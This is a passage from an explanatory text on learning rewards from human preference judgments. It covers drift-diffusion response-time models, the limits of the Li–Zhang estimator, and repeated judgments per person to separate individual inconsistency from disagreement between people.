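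Response times can distinguish a stronger preference from a steadier judgment, which choices alone cannot. Suppose one judge prefers A to B 88% of the time and another 73% of the time. In the drift-diffusion model, if the first judge takes 3.3 times as long as the second on average, their utility gaps are equal, but the first requires twice as much evidence before choosing. If the first judge takes 18% less time, both require the same amount of evidence, and the first judge's utility gap is twice as large.

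The comparison assumes that evidence fluctuates equally strongly for both judges. If one judge's fluctuations, drift and barrier all doubled, her choices and decision times would not change, so the unit of utility now depends on the strength of these fluctuations.

Decision times help most with strong preferences. Telling a pair that splits 99 to 1 from one that splits 99.9 to 0.1 takes many judgments from choices alone, but with the same barrier the average decision time is about a third shorter for the more lopsided pair. Li, Zhang and colleagues estimate feature weights by dividing the average choice by the average decision time for each pair and fitting a linear regression to these ratios. They tested this on three data sets of human choices and decision times, using a learner that had a fixed amount of the person's time to find the best option. Adding decision times consistently lowered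 the error rate.

However, they fitted the drift-diffusion model to each participant and simulated new choices and response times from it, so the data followed the model that the estimator assumes. They also treat the time a person needs to take in the options as constant. Ignoring this time made little difference in their simulations, but reading two long chatbot answers can take much longer than choosing between them. They warn that crowdworkers' attention varies, which would make their response times less reliable.

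Later work extends the idea to other kinds of reward learning. *Preference Learning with Response Time* (2025) uses a loss designed so that small errors in the estimated model of response times don't bias the learned reward. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) considers a model that infers the reward weights of a new type of person from example judgments, without further training. It proves that no such model can do this for all possible weights from choices alone, but that a model can if it also has response times. The result assumes that choices follow a drift-diffusion model with the same barrier for everyone, and that there are several judges of each type with identical reward weights.

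### Asking the same person again

Having each person judge the same pair twice can show how much of the variation in choices comes from individuals wavering and how much from people disagreeing with each other, without a model of decision times. If p is an individual's probability of choosing A, people contradict themselves at a rate equal to the average of 2p(1 − p). Two different people disagree at the rate 2P(1 − P), where P is the population's rate of choosing A. The first rate divided by the second is the share of the variation that comes from wavering. If individuals contradict themselves 21% of the time and two people disagree 42% of the time, half the variation comes from wavering and half from disagreement.

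Asking each person to judge the same pair twice can distinguish the population with the unhappy minority from one in which everybody gains 0.10 from the new option. The new option wins 53% of comparisons in both populations, but people contradict themselves 30% of the time in the first and 50% in the second. A standard power calculation suggests that about 50 people would give an 80% chance of detecting this difference at the 5% level.

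Two judgments per person still don't determine whether the average utility is positive. Suppose 35% of people gain 3 from the option and 65% lose 0.87, for an average gain of 0.48. The option wins 53% of comparisons and people contradict themselves 30% of the time, just as in the population with the unhappy minority, where the average was −0.2. A third judgment per person distinguishes the two populations, because the share of people who choose the option exactly twice is 30% in the population with the negative average and 16% in the other. Detecting this difference takes about 75 people and 225 judgments for a single pair, while most developers collect one judgment per pair. Interpreting the averages still requires everyone to have the same noise scale.

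With a fixed number of judgments, repetition also means asking fewer people. If N people judge a pair once, the variance of the estimated choice rate is P(1 − P)/N. If half as many people judge it twice, the variance is (P(1 − P) + V)/N, where V is the variance of p across people. The variance therefore stays the same if people are all alike, but doubles if they all have fixed preferences, since the second answer then adds no information. For the population with the unhappy minority, it rises by 39%.

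These calculations assume that a person's answers are independent given her preferences. People who remember their first answer may repeat it to seem consistent, which makes one person's wavering look like disagreement between people. Mixing in other questions, as Tversky did, reduces this risk. Longer gaps between repetitions also reduce it, but they give people more time to change their minds.
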